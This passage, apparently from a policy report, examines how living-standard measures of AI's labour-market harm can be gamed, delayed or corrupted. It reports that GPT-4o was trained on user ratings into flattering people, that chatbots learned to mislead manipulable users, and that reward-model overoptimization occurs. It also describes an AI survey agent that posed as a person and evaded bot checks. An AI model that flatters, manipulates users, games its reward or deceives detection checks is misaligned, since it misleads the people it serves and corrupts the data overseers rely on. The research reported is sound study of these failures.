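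Comparing firms can also miss harm that spreads through competition. If an insurer with good AI wins customers from a rival that has none, the rival may stop hiring. There is therefore stronger evidence that hiring of young people for office jobs has fallen than there is for any estimate of how much of the fall is due to AI.

### Linking exposure scores to living-standard surveys

Researchers have already combined exposure scores with time diaries in the United States and with life-satisfaction data in Germany. Doing this quickly enough for an early warning would require more detailed questions and larger samples of exposed workers.

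Surveys would have to record each person's occupation in detail. An answer such as "office worker" groups claims clerks with managers, so interviewers should ask for a job title and main tasks, then match the answer to a standard occupation code. Exposure scores and surveys may use different codes. Massenkoff and McCrory, for example, needed a published conversion table to match their scores to the Current Population Survey. If such a table merges two occupations, it can hide harm to one of them.

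The survey also needs to record the job people had before the harm. If a translator loses her work and becomes a delivery driver, a survey that asks only about her present job would add her low rating to the drivers' average. Graduates who have never worked need a different question, such as what they studied or which jobs they have applied for.

Panels solve much of this problem because they record the translator's old job before she loses it. They also reduce noise, because each person is compared with herself. If people's ladder ratings in two rounds correlate at 0.6, the smallest detectable change in the gap from one quarter to the next falls from 0.30 to about 0.19, with the same 5,500 respondents. But people drop out of panels, and those who have lost their jobs and had to move may be the hardest to reach.

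A statistical agency could find enough exposed workers by selecting them from its own records. For a survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark's national statistical office used its records to select 115,000 people by occupation and workplace, and invited them through their official digital mailboxes. About 22 percent answered. At that response rate, an agency would have to invite about 90,000 people to get the 20,000 answers needed to detect a fall of 0.08 on the ladder. The Danish researchers could also link each answer to monthly pay and hours, so a similar survey could ask instead about things payroll records don't cover, such as whether people are behind on rent.

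The agency should choose its exposure scores before it looks at the results. According to a Brookings review, several clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much people use AI for it, so switching scores could make harm to clerks appear or disappear. The agency will also need to update the scores as AI improves. If it keeps using the old scores alongside the new ones, analysts can check whether a change in the results comes from a change in workers' lives or only from a change in the list of exposed jobs.

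## What happens to each measure when it becomes a target

An agency that fixes its exposure scores in advance can't later pick the ones that give a convenient answer, but other people will still have reasons to influence a measure once money or votes depend on it. Goodhart's law dates from 1975, but the American psychologist Donald Campbell had already noticed the problem independently, as Manheim notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020). Campbell added that basing decisions on an indicator corrupts the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, a school under pressure to raise its maths scores may stop teaching music.

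### Four ways a target can go wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Suppose a government interviews 100 people in each town and gives extra money to the towns with the lowest average life ratings. The towns' true averages vary around 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the sampling error has the same standard deviation. On average, half of the gap between a town's score and 7.0 is then noise, so a town that scores 6.4 probably has a true average of about 6.7. The next year it will probably score about 6.7 even if the money had no effect, and the programme will look like a success.

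How much targeting damages a measure depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that if errors follow a bell curve, the cases with the most extreme scores are still extreme, though less so than they appear. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, the relationship can reverse among the top scores, so that higher scores go with lower true values. In a spending survey, a few typing errors that turned $3,000 into $30 could fill a list of the poorest households with families who are doing fine.

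Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. Most people who work 60 hours a week would be better off working 50. But a government that kept rewarding shorter hours would end up treating people with no work as the best off.

In causal Goodhart, a government acts on something that correlates with a good life but doesn't cause it. For example, families who often eat out tend to have secure incomes. Restaurant vouchers would lead more families to eat out without making their incomes more secure.

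In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims deliberately games the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

People game a measure in different directions. A government usually wants its citizens to look better off, while a town or household that hopes for aid has a reason to look worse off. Firms try to avoid costs that depend on the measure. In France, where many regulations began to apply at 50 employees, Luis Garicano and colleagues (2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. A levy on firms that replaced 50 or more workers with AI would therefore give firms a reason to manipulate even payroll counts, which are hard to fake. An AI system trained to raise a rating can also do so without anyone intending to cheat.

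### False prices and a withheld survey

A government that controls the price index can alter inflation-adjusted spending without changing the spending survey. Argentina's government intervened in its national statistics institute in January 2007, and economists later suspected that the official inflation figures were too low. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) tested this with software that recorded every price on the website of the country's largest supermarket each day. Between October 2007 and March 2011, these prices rose an average of 20.1 percent a year, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose 8.4 percent a year.

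If a family's spending rose by 20 percent in a year when prices also rose by 20 percent, it could buy no more than before. But an analyst who used the official inflation rate of 8.4 percent would conclude that the family's living standard had risen by almost 11 percent. Understated inflation also distorted the official poverty and growth figures. Cavallo estimated that 25.9 percent of Argentines were poor in early 2011, not the official 9.9 percent, and that the economy was growing by 0.5 percent a year, not the official 10 percent.

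Argentina's official inflation rate still rose and fell at about the right times, including during the 2009 recession, so an analyst who checked only whether it responded to events would have found nothing wrong. In 2013, six years after the intervention, the International Monetary Fund reprimanded Argentina for under-reporting inflation, according to Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026).

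Delaying an update can also distort an index. In February 2026 Argentina's government postponed a new price index whose method had been ready for over a year. The economy minister said the new index would have to wait until inflation had come down, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that changing the index now "makes virtually no difference".

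El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports an outside estimate, by Qualy, that prices had risen 344.3 percent since December 2023 under the postponed method, 15.5 percentage points more than under the old one. The postponed method puts the price level only about 3.6 percent higher, but an error of that size would hide more than half of the 6 percent cut in spending that Ganong and Noel found when people became unemployed.

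India's government withheld an entire spending survey. In November 2019, a leaked official report showed that average spending per person, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by 3.7 percent between 2011–12 and 2017–18. Deccan Herald's *Govt junks NSO survey pointing to decline in spending* reports that the statistics ministry decided within hours not to release the survey, citing data quality. A minister later told the Rajya Sabha (2019), the upper house of parliament, that the ministry had expected to publish the results in June.

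The official objection had some substance. According to minutes that Scroll.in describes, members of the statistical commission thought the survey missed goods and services that people received through welfare programmes. The Center for Global Development's *Is India's Consumption Really Falling?* also doubted the result. The survey implied that total consumption had grown by about 1 percent a year and the national accounts implied more than 7 percent, while the output of consumer goods had grown by 4.8 percent. The paper found both official figures implausible and argued that the government should release the survey so that others could look for the fault. But according to records of the Parliament of India, the 2011–12 survey was still the latest one published when the next survey began in August 2022. The first results from the new survey came out in February 2024.

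Spending can also rise because people are borrowing, and the figures then look healthy until the debts fall due. After the 1997 financial crisis, South Korea's government encouraged people to use credit cards, partly through tax deductions. Card debt rose sharply, many borrowers defaulted, and consumer spending fell in 2003. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Emil Verner (2017) found that across 30 countries, a rise in household debt relative to GDP tended to precede slower growth and higher unemployment. Anyone who watches spending for signs of harm should also watch household debt.

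### Poverty scores just below the cutoff

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who received social benefits. Interviewers asked households about their housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, people with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

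The central government gave municipal officials the formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew over time. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such difference.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and usually got the same numbers, so most of the cheating must have involved changing the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey.

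The jump was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that some politicians traded eligibility for votes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of Colombia's health and social security budget.

Households also give misleading answers. In a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2018) had the government add a question about flat-screen televisions to the census it used to target aid. Björkegren and colleagues report that people in the affected areas then under-reported ownership by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. Television sales did not fall, so people seem to have kept buying televisions but not reported them. They under-reported even though the follow-up survey did not affect who received aid. Keeping an early-warning survey separate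 from benefit decisions should therefore help only if respondents know about the separation and believe it.

A government can honestly improve a deprivation index without improving lives as much as the index suggests. From 2014 India paid for tens of millions of household latrines, and the global poverty index counts whether a household has a toilet but not whether anyone uses it. Aashish Gupta and colleagues (2019) revisited villages in four northern states after four years of the campaign. The share of households with a latrine had risen from about 37 to 71 percent, but about 23 percent of people who had one at home still defecated in the open, the same share as before. The campaign did a lot of good, because open defecation fell from about 70 to 44 percent of people, but the rise in latrine ownership made the improvement look bigger than it was.

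A rich country that tracked health insurance could make the same mistake. If it gave every displaced worker a policy that paid nothing until the patient had spent $8,000, the insurance indicator would improve, but many of those workers would still skip the doctor. Asking them about missed care as well would reveal the problem.

### Working hours that nobody writes down

The best evidence of gaming in time records comes from American hospitals. Since 2003, doctors in training have been limited to an average of 80 hours a week, and a hospital that breaks the limit risks losing accreditation for its training programme. Trainees record their own hours, and they would also be harmed if their programme lost accreditation. When Brian Drolet and colleagues (2013) surveyed more than 6,000 trainees, about 43 percent admitted falsifying their hours to appear compliant.

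National time diaries are safer for now because nobody gains or loses by the answers. That could change if, for example, employers had to pay a penalty when AI lengthened their staff's working day. A manager could then ask staff to record an evening spent checking a chatbot's work as "learning", and the diary would understate paid work. The day would still add up to 24 hours because the hidden work would be counted as another activity.

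Statisticians can also change the result by redefining leisure. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) found that American men gained between 6 and 9 hours of leisure a week from 1965 to 2003, depending on the definition. Playing with a child, gardening and looking after a pet could all count as leisure or as work. A government that wanted to show that AI had given people more free time could choose the widest definition without falsifying any diaries.

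### Coached answers and shifting scales

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer predicted that happiness statistics would lose their value if governments tried to maximise them, because governments would manipulate the figures and citizens would answer strategically. There seems to be no well-documented case of a government falsifying its national life-satisfaction figures, but little money has depended on them so far.

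The National Student Survey, in which final-year students at British universities rate their courses, gives some idea of what could happen when a satisfaction survey becomes a target. Newspapers use the ratings in league tables. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University telling psychology students that employers would value their degrees less if the course got a poor rating. The national funding council removed the department's results from that year's survey.

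Respondents lose nothing by giving a false answer. Suppose a benefit for workers in AI-exposed jobs depended on their average life rating, and one in ten of them answered three steps lower than they felt. The average would fall by 0.3 of a step, nearly four times the drop from a ten-percentage-point rise in unemployment among these workers. The questionnaire's designers can also easily shift the average, as Gallup did by accident when it asked about politics before asking people to rate their lives.

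The meaning of the scale can change even if nobody games it. A person who rated her life 7 five years ago may rate it 7 again today, but now say that it was only a 5 back then. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used such recollections to adjust decades of American data. In the adjusted data, Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the raw ratings barely moved. They use the same idea to explain why Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction during the war as before it. Memory is unreliable, and people may exaggerate how much their lives have changed, so the size of the correction is uncertain. But if ratings can stay almost unchanged during a war, they might also do so during a slow loss of good jobs.

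### AI systems trained on user ratings

AI developers also collect user ratings and can train a system to raise them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

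OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery. This early assessment did not isolate how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

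The checks before release had the same weakness. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The company now says it will block a release over such doubts even when the metrics are good. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) had already recommended combining several metrics with qualitative accounts. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

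Laboratory work suggests that this kind of problem gets worse with more training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers trained a language model to score well with an automated judge, then checked its answers with a second judge that stood in for human opinion. The first judge's score kept rising, while the second's rose and then fell. The paper also gives an example of causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may learn to reward length, and the model will then produce longer answers that are no better.

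Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to identify and mislead these users, even when they made up only 2 percent of the total. The chatbots behaved well with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the problem.

Real people also give high ratings to answers that don't help them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Those people became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated the flattering answers as better. If a developer trained a chatbot to raise users' answers to "how satisfied are you with your life?", it might likewise learn to get cheerful answers from users without improving their lives. The ratings would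 then be useless for detecting whether AI was harming its users.

Developers could also alter the records of AI use that researchers who study payroll data rely on. If a tax depended on Anthropic's exposure score, which gives automated tasks double weight, a developer could add a button for the user to approve each step. The score would fall even though a claims clerk's employer would need her no more than before.

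### Which defences have worked

Collecting data independently is the best-tested way to expose a false statistic. Cavallo first showed that online supermarket prices could match official figures in countries that reported inflation honestly. In Chile, inflation averaged 3.0 percent online and 3.2 percent in the official data, and in Venezuela it averaged 27 and 29 percent. These matches made it hard to blame the method for the gap between online and official inflation in Argentina. However, the data came from only one or two shops per country and covered at most about half of the official basket, so they would not reveal a false figure for rent or electricity.

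A government can keep publishing a false figure after it has been exposed, and may punish the people who exposed it. Argentina fined consultancies that published their own inflation figures, and GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that one of them stopped, citing "unjust persecution". Cavallo could continue because he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collected the prices over the internet.

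Statistical tests are also an easy way to spot suspicious figures. Benford's law says that in many kinds of data, about 30 percent of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9. *Tampering with inflation data* (Miranda Zanetti, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2019) found that Argentina's official inflation figures from 2006 to 2015 do not fit this pattern. Such a test can show that a series is odd, but not what the true figures were.

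Audits work if the auditor doesn't depend on the people being audited. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid these auditors from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. An agency could check deprivation surveys the same way, by sending a second interviewer to a few hundred randomly chosen households. In Colombia, the jump at the cutoff was smaller in places with more newspaper readers and more community organisations. Camacho and Conover treat this as only suggestive, because such places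 differ in other ways.

Keeping the formula secret can work for a while. Colombia's jump appeared only after officials had received the formula. But a secret can leak, and people who lose a benefit reasonably expect to hear why. Many companies therefore keep their rules secret and also update them regularly. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, updating sometimes took many rounds to reach a stable rule, or never reached one, because people kept adapting. Rotating survey questions also makes it impossible to compare answers to the changed questions from one year to the next. An agency could keep half the questions fixed and draw the rest from a large public list, so that people can't predict which of the listed questions it will ask.

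Another approach is to publish the rule but base it on things that are hard to fake. Björkegren and colleagues tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid people for changing a single habit, such as sending more texts, which showed how easy each habit was to change. People could easily send more texts but found it harder to get others to contact them. Simple averages were easier to change than complicated patterns. The researchers then built a scoring rule that gave less weight to whatever was easy to change.

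In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, to people whose phone use made them look like a particular type of person, such as a high earner. When the rule was secret, people often changed their habits in the wrong direction. Revealing an ordinary scoring rule raised its typical error by 23 percent, from $4.00 to $4.93. The gaming-resistant rule had a typical error of $4.31 after people had seen it, about 8 percent higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. In weeks when nobody was gaming the rules, its error was about 1 percent higher than the ordinary rule's.

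This is good evidence that a public rule can survive gaming, but the rules were inaccurate to begin with. The typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3, and phone habits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's incomes. The participants were also volunteers playing for small sums, a week at a time. With a year's rent at stake, people would put in more effort and share what they learned.

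The principle applies to living-standard measures too. A landlord's letter about unpaid rent is harder to fake than a survey answer, and a bank record is harder still. Life ratings have no such record to check them against. The best available check is whether people who report a sudden fall have also lost work or income, but this would wrongly cast doubt on anyone whose harm shows up only in how they feel.

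### Who could move each measure

A single household can do little to change measured national spending, but a government that controls the price index can change the inflation-adjusted figure for the whole country. Life ratings are easier for individuals to distort than for governments, because any respondent can shade an answer and no record can prove it false. Deprivation scores create the strongest incentive to cheat because governments already use them to distribute money, though falsification in Colombia left clear traces.

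| Measure | Who could move it most easily | What it would cost them | How others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Governments, through prices or withheld surveys; lenders, through easy credit | Little at first, but lost credibility or bad debts later | Prices collected independently, missed publication dates, rising household debt |
| Multidimensional poverty | Local officials and applicants; governments that build facilities nobody uses | Little once they know the formula | Scores bunched below a cutoff, identical answers, repeat visits, questions about use |
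| Time use | Employers and their staff; statisticians who define leisure | Little, since people report their own hours | Login or building-entry records, results under several definitions |
| Subjective wellbeing | Respondents, questionnaire designers and AI systems trained on ratings | Almost nothing | A random half of the sample on the old questionnaire, sudden falls without any loss of work or income |

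## Whether the data will keep arriving and stay genuine

A measure can also fail without anyone trying to influence it, if an agency stops collecting the data, people stop answering, or chatbots answer in their place. US agencies have lost data and respondents since the start of 2025, and some online surveys now seem to contain many machine-written answers.

### A dismissal, a late release and a shutdown

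On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a report showed weak job growth in July and large downward revisions for May and June. He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence. A year later, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that no evidence of manipulation had emerged and that the Bureau had kept publishing bad news, including job losses. Her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a Bureau economist, took office on 11 August 2026. He has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that the Bureau will announce it in advance.

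Staffing may be the bigger problem. More than a third of the Bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and most of the jobs it has advertised since are entry-level. It has also cut the number of prices it samples for the consumer price index, which analysts need to adjust household spending for inflation.

The 2024 spending results were due on 23 September 2025. Axios' *Bureau of Labor Statistics postpones key data report* (2025) reports that the Bureau postponed them a few days earlier, seven weeks after McEntarfer's dismissal, without giving a reason. The Bureau's *Consumer Expenditures 2024 News Release Rescheduled* (2025) gives a technical explanation: staff had found a discrepancy in items affected by a new questionnaire, which was meant to make the survey easier to answer. The Bureau moved the release to 30 October, and the government shutdown then delayed it until 19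 December.

The shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025. For the first time in its history, the Bureau could not publish a monthly unemployment rate. Employers keep payroll records, so it could still collect October's job count afterwards, but it did not go back to ask households about October. Miller and Pitts (2026) point out in *More than Missing Data* that measures comparing the same people a year apart are therefore also missing for October 2026.

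Interviewers for the spending surveys did not resume work until 5 December. They could still ask about large purchases in October and November, because the interviews about them cover three months. The two-week diaries of smaller purchases, such as groceries, contain no data for either month, so the Bureau counted the September and December diaries twice.

Stockburger and Perrins tested this repair by deleting October and November from the 2024 data. The average for a typical item changed by only 0.2 percent, but its standard error rose by about 9 percent, roughly the increase expected from losing a sixth of the sample. A quarter of the items came out at least 3.5 percent too low.

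The autumn of 2024 was ordinary, however, whereas in October 2025 many federal employees were going without pay. If they bought less food until the money arrived, diaries from September and December would not show it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The impact of the 2025 federal lapse in appropriations* acknowledges that nobody can measure the true effect of the missing data. The time-use survey has the same weakness, because diaries from 12 November onwards have to represent almost the whole quarter. The Bureau's *Federal Government Shutdown* adds that few of the people due for interview during the shutdown answered later.

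A government shutdown could easily disrupt the data again. A second, partial shutdown delayed the January 2026 jobs report, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Says It Will Delay January Jobs Report Due to Shutdown* (2026).

### The end of the food-security survey

One measure of hardship has stopped. The Census Bureau had asked households every year since 1995 whether they could afford enough food. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture, which used the answers for its annual report, ended the agreement behind the survey. The department called its food-security studies "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous", according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that objected to the decision.

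The last report from the US government's annual food survey came out on 30 December 2025. *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2024* (McConnell, 2026) cites its main finding that 13.7 percent of households had trouble affording food at some point in 2024. *Trump Cuts Food Survey, Raising Hunger Data Concerns* (To Vima, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 experts were blaming changes to food aid for rising hunger. There was no longer an official annual figure to check this against. Other surveys can ask about food, but a new series would have no earlier figures for comparison. If AI made more families go hungry in 2027, this survey would have been one of the most direct ways to find out.

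### Fewer people answer

The unemployment rate and the fast poverty estimates depend on the Current Population Survey, which also supplies the households for the time-use survey. Miller and Pitts report that the Current Population Survey's response rate fell from 90 percent in 2013 to 82 percent in February 2020 and to less than 70 percent in 2024. It fell almost five more percentage points between September and November 2025.

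By February 2026 the overall response rate was back on its earlier downward trend, but only because households that had joined before the shutdown were answering more than expected. Newer households were answering less, and the last of the older ones will leave the survey by January 2027. Miller and Pitts cite an estimate that analysts now need two months of data to measure unemployment as precisely as they once could with one.

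Averaging more months doesn't help if the people in trouble are the ones who stop answering. Research that Miller and Pitts cite suggests that people without work are more likely to drop out. Suppose that 10 percent of claims clerks are unemployed, and that 60 percent of the unemployed and 70 percent of the employed respond. The survey would put unemployment at 8.7 percent. If the true rate rose to 12 percent while the response rate among the unemployed fell to 50 percent, the survey would show 8.9 percent, an increase of 0.2 points instead of 2. Statisticians adjust for differences in response by age, sex and race, but they can't adjust directly for differences by employment status, because that is what they are trying to measure.

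In Britain, the response rate to the Labour Force Survey fell from about 39 percent in 2019 to about 17 percent in the third quarter of 2023. Response was so low that in October 2023 the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual employment and unemployment estimates, and until February 2024 it published substitutes based on payroll tax records and benefit claims. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, later compared the survey with tax records and estimated that the survey was missing about 930,000 workers. Employment had therefore recovered from the pandemic better than the survey suggested, and someone looking for harm from AI could have mistaken the missing workers for lost jobs. The office has since interviewed more households and sent interviewers back to people's homes.

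### AI agents that take surveys

Online surveys are a cheap way to replace missing respondents, but many rely on opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which pay members for each survey. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a study in the journal PNAS of an AI agent he had built to take such surveys. The agent stayed in character as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 checks for automated answers, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

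According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. A few false answers can change the predicted winner in a close race, but wellbeing averages are sensitive to them too. In an opt-in survey of 5,500 people with an average life rating of 7, adding 52 false answers of zero would lower the average by about 0.07 of a step.

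Agents that answer surveys only to collect the payment could do damage that is harder to notice. Suppose that people in exposed jobs rate their lives at 7.0 on average, and agents claiming to have such jobs answer 7.5. If the agents' share of that group grew from 5 to 20 percent, the group's average would rise by 0.075. That would almost cancel the fall of 0.08 that a 10-point rise in unemployment would cause. An agent asked for a time diary would probably describe an ordinary day with eight hours at work. In a panel that questions the same people every year, the agent would look like a member who always responds and never loses a job.

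Researchers dispute how common such agents are. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing one survey is much easier than staying in a well-run panel, which tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood has not released his code. PNAS rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that runs such a panel.

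Prolific also paid for a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16 percent of responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch, for its article *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders could not verify the findings because Prolific had not shared its detection tool.

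Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at Mechanical Turk, with most between 8 and 20 percent. Some failures probably came from people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and each platform's sample was small. Still, a researcher who chose the wrong platform could get answers very different from the public's.

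One agent in the study was never caught. Its designer knew all the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore think nobody would use such an agent to make money. That cost would matter much less to someone who wanted to change the survey's result, and it will probably fall.

Insincere survey answers are also a problem. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people in which 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Insincere respondents were especially likely to say they were under 30, the age group in which payroll data show the clearest losses.

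A small number of bogus respondents can distort a survey's results for a small group. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people includes 500 bogus respondents, and 1 percent of the genuine ones are recently laid-off clerks. If one in ten of the bogus respondents also claims to be a laid-off clerk, about a third of the people recorded in that group will be bogus.

### Checking that respondents are real

Screening helps somewhat. Mercer found that including questions nobody could truthfully answer yes to removed nearly all the people who agreed with everything. Matching respondents to voter records made the data slightly worse, because it mostly removed honest people who did not want to give their name and address. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that AI agents often admitted what they were and declined surveys meant for people, so clear instructions may stop some agents, but they would not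 stop one that someone had told to lie.

Surveys are safer from fraud when people cannot sign themselves up. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, picks home addresses at random and invites people by post. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* estimates that a cheat could earn about $22 a month from its panel, compared with $30,000 from running several false accounts on opt-in surveys. But recruiting this way is expensive and few people join. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a response rate of 3 percent for one survey in 2026, after counting everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage. The answers almost certainly come from humans, but those humans are unusually willing to take part.

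Interviewing people in person prevents an AI from answering the survey, but the Census Bureau says that labour and travel costs are rising and that it has to contact more households to reach its target (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, 2026). It makes sense to interview a random part of the sample in person, as a check on the rest.

The main US measures are fairly well protected for now, because the spending and time-use surveys choose their households and use interviewers, and Gallup recruits its panel at random. Surveys about AI are more exposed. Hartley and colleagues, for example, recruited workers for their survey on job fears through Dynata, a commercial panel company.

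### What happens when a company owns the data

Payroll firms, banks and AI companies don't depend on people answering questions. Their records kept arriving during the shutdown, and they cover enough people to show what is happening in small groups. But the records describe each company's customers, and the mix of customers changes. If a bank has 100 account holders who each spend $3,000 a month and then signs up ten students who each spend $1,500, its average falls by 4.5 percent although nobody has cut back. An analyst can avoid this by following only the original customers, but would then miss the young people most likely to be struggling.

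Estimates of AI use can depend heavily on which businesses are counted. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, found that 48 percent of the businesses it serves were paying for AI in February 2026, while the Census Bureau's survey put AI use at 18 percent of all businesses. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, lists estimates for 2025 that range from 9 to 78 percent. Official figures can also jump when the survey question changes. The Census Bureau's figure rose from 10 to 17 percent when it began asking about AI used in any business function rather than in producing goods and services.

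Goldschlag also warns that a company can stop publishing data when doing so is no longer profitable. The American Prospect reported in October 2025 that ADP, which had given the Federal Reserve detailed payroll data for years, had stopped late that summer. The Fed lost this private source just before the shutdown cut off the official one. ADP later began publishing a weekly estimate, which is useful but much less detailed.

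AI companies have the most direct interest in the results, since a finding that their products put people out of work could bring taxes or regulation. Other researchers can test Anthropic's published exposure scores, but they can't inspect the private conversations the company used to work out how people use Claude. That is a reason to check its findings with a different measure of exposure, as the Cleveland Fed did.

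### Plans for better official data

The most definite plan is to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics intends to do this for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). As of July 2026, the plan still needed clearance from the White House budget office. Researchers could use the answers to see whether people who use AI work longer or have more leisure, but at the survey's usual pace, the first full year of results would not appear until mid-2028.

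Goldschlag's most useful proposal would add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds from millions of state unemployment insurance records. The Bureau could take occupations from people's tax returns, or states could require employers to report them, as Washington State has begun to do. The records come out about nine months late, so the Ohio clerk who loses her job in January 2027 would appear in the data around the end of that year. That is slower than ADP, but no company could withdraw the data, and they would cover nearly all employees, though still not the self-employed.

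He also wants AI companies to share customer lists with statistical agencies under strict privacy rules. The agencies could then compare hiring at firms that buy AI with hiring elsewhere, without relying on the AI companies' own analysis. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have the Labor Department publish combined data on AI and the workforce.

Goldschlag expects some of his changes to need extra money, though most build on existing surveys and records. For scale, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 budget was about $700 million, or $2 per American.

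These plans would mostly improve data on jobs and AI use, but the government has stopped asking whether families can afford food. Goldschlag proposes adding questions about AI to the Current Population Survey, which used to include the food questions. If the same households answered both sets, researchers could see whether people in jobs exposed to AI were starting to have trouble affording food.

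## When an alarm should lead to action

Even when the data are timely and genuine, a government needs time to act on them. A warning is early enough if it leaves the government enough time to start a policy before the harm that the policy can still prevent. That includes time to decide what to do, unless the government has fixed its response in advance.

If the Ohio claims clerk loses her job on 15 January 2027, data on that loss can't save her job, but a government could still prevent the sharp cut in her spending when her benefits run out in late July. If extending benefits took three months, the warning would have to come by late April. The official payroll count, bank card data and Stanford's payroll results would be out by then, and the quarterly wellbeing poll might be too. The time-use survey would come 14 months too late and the annual spending survey 18 months too late.

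### How long each response takes to start

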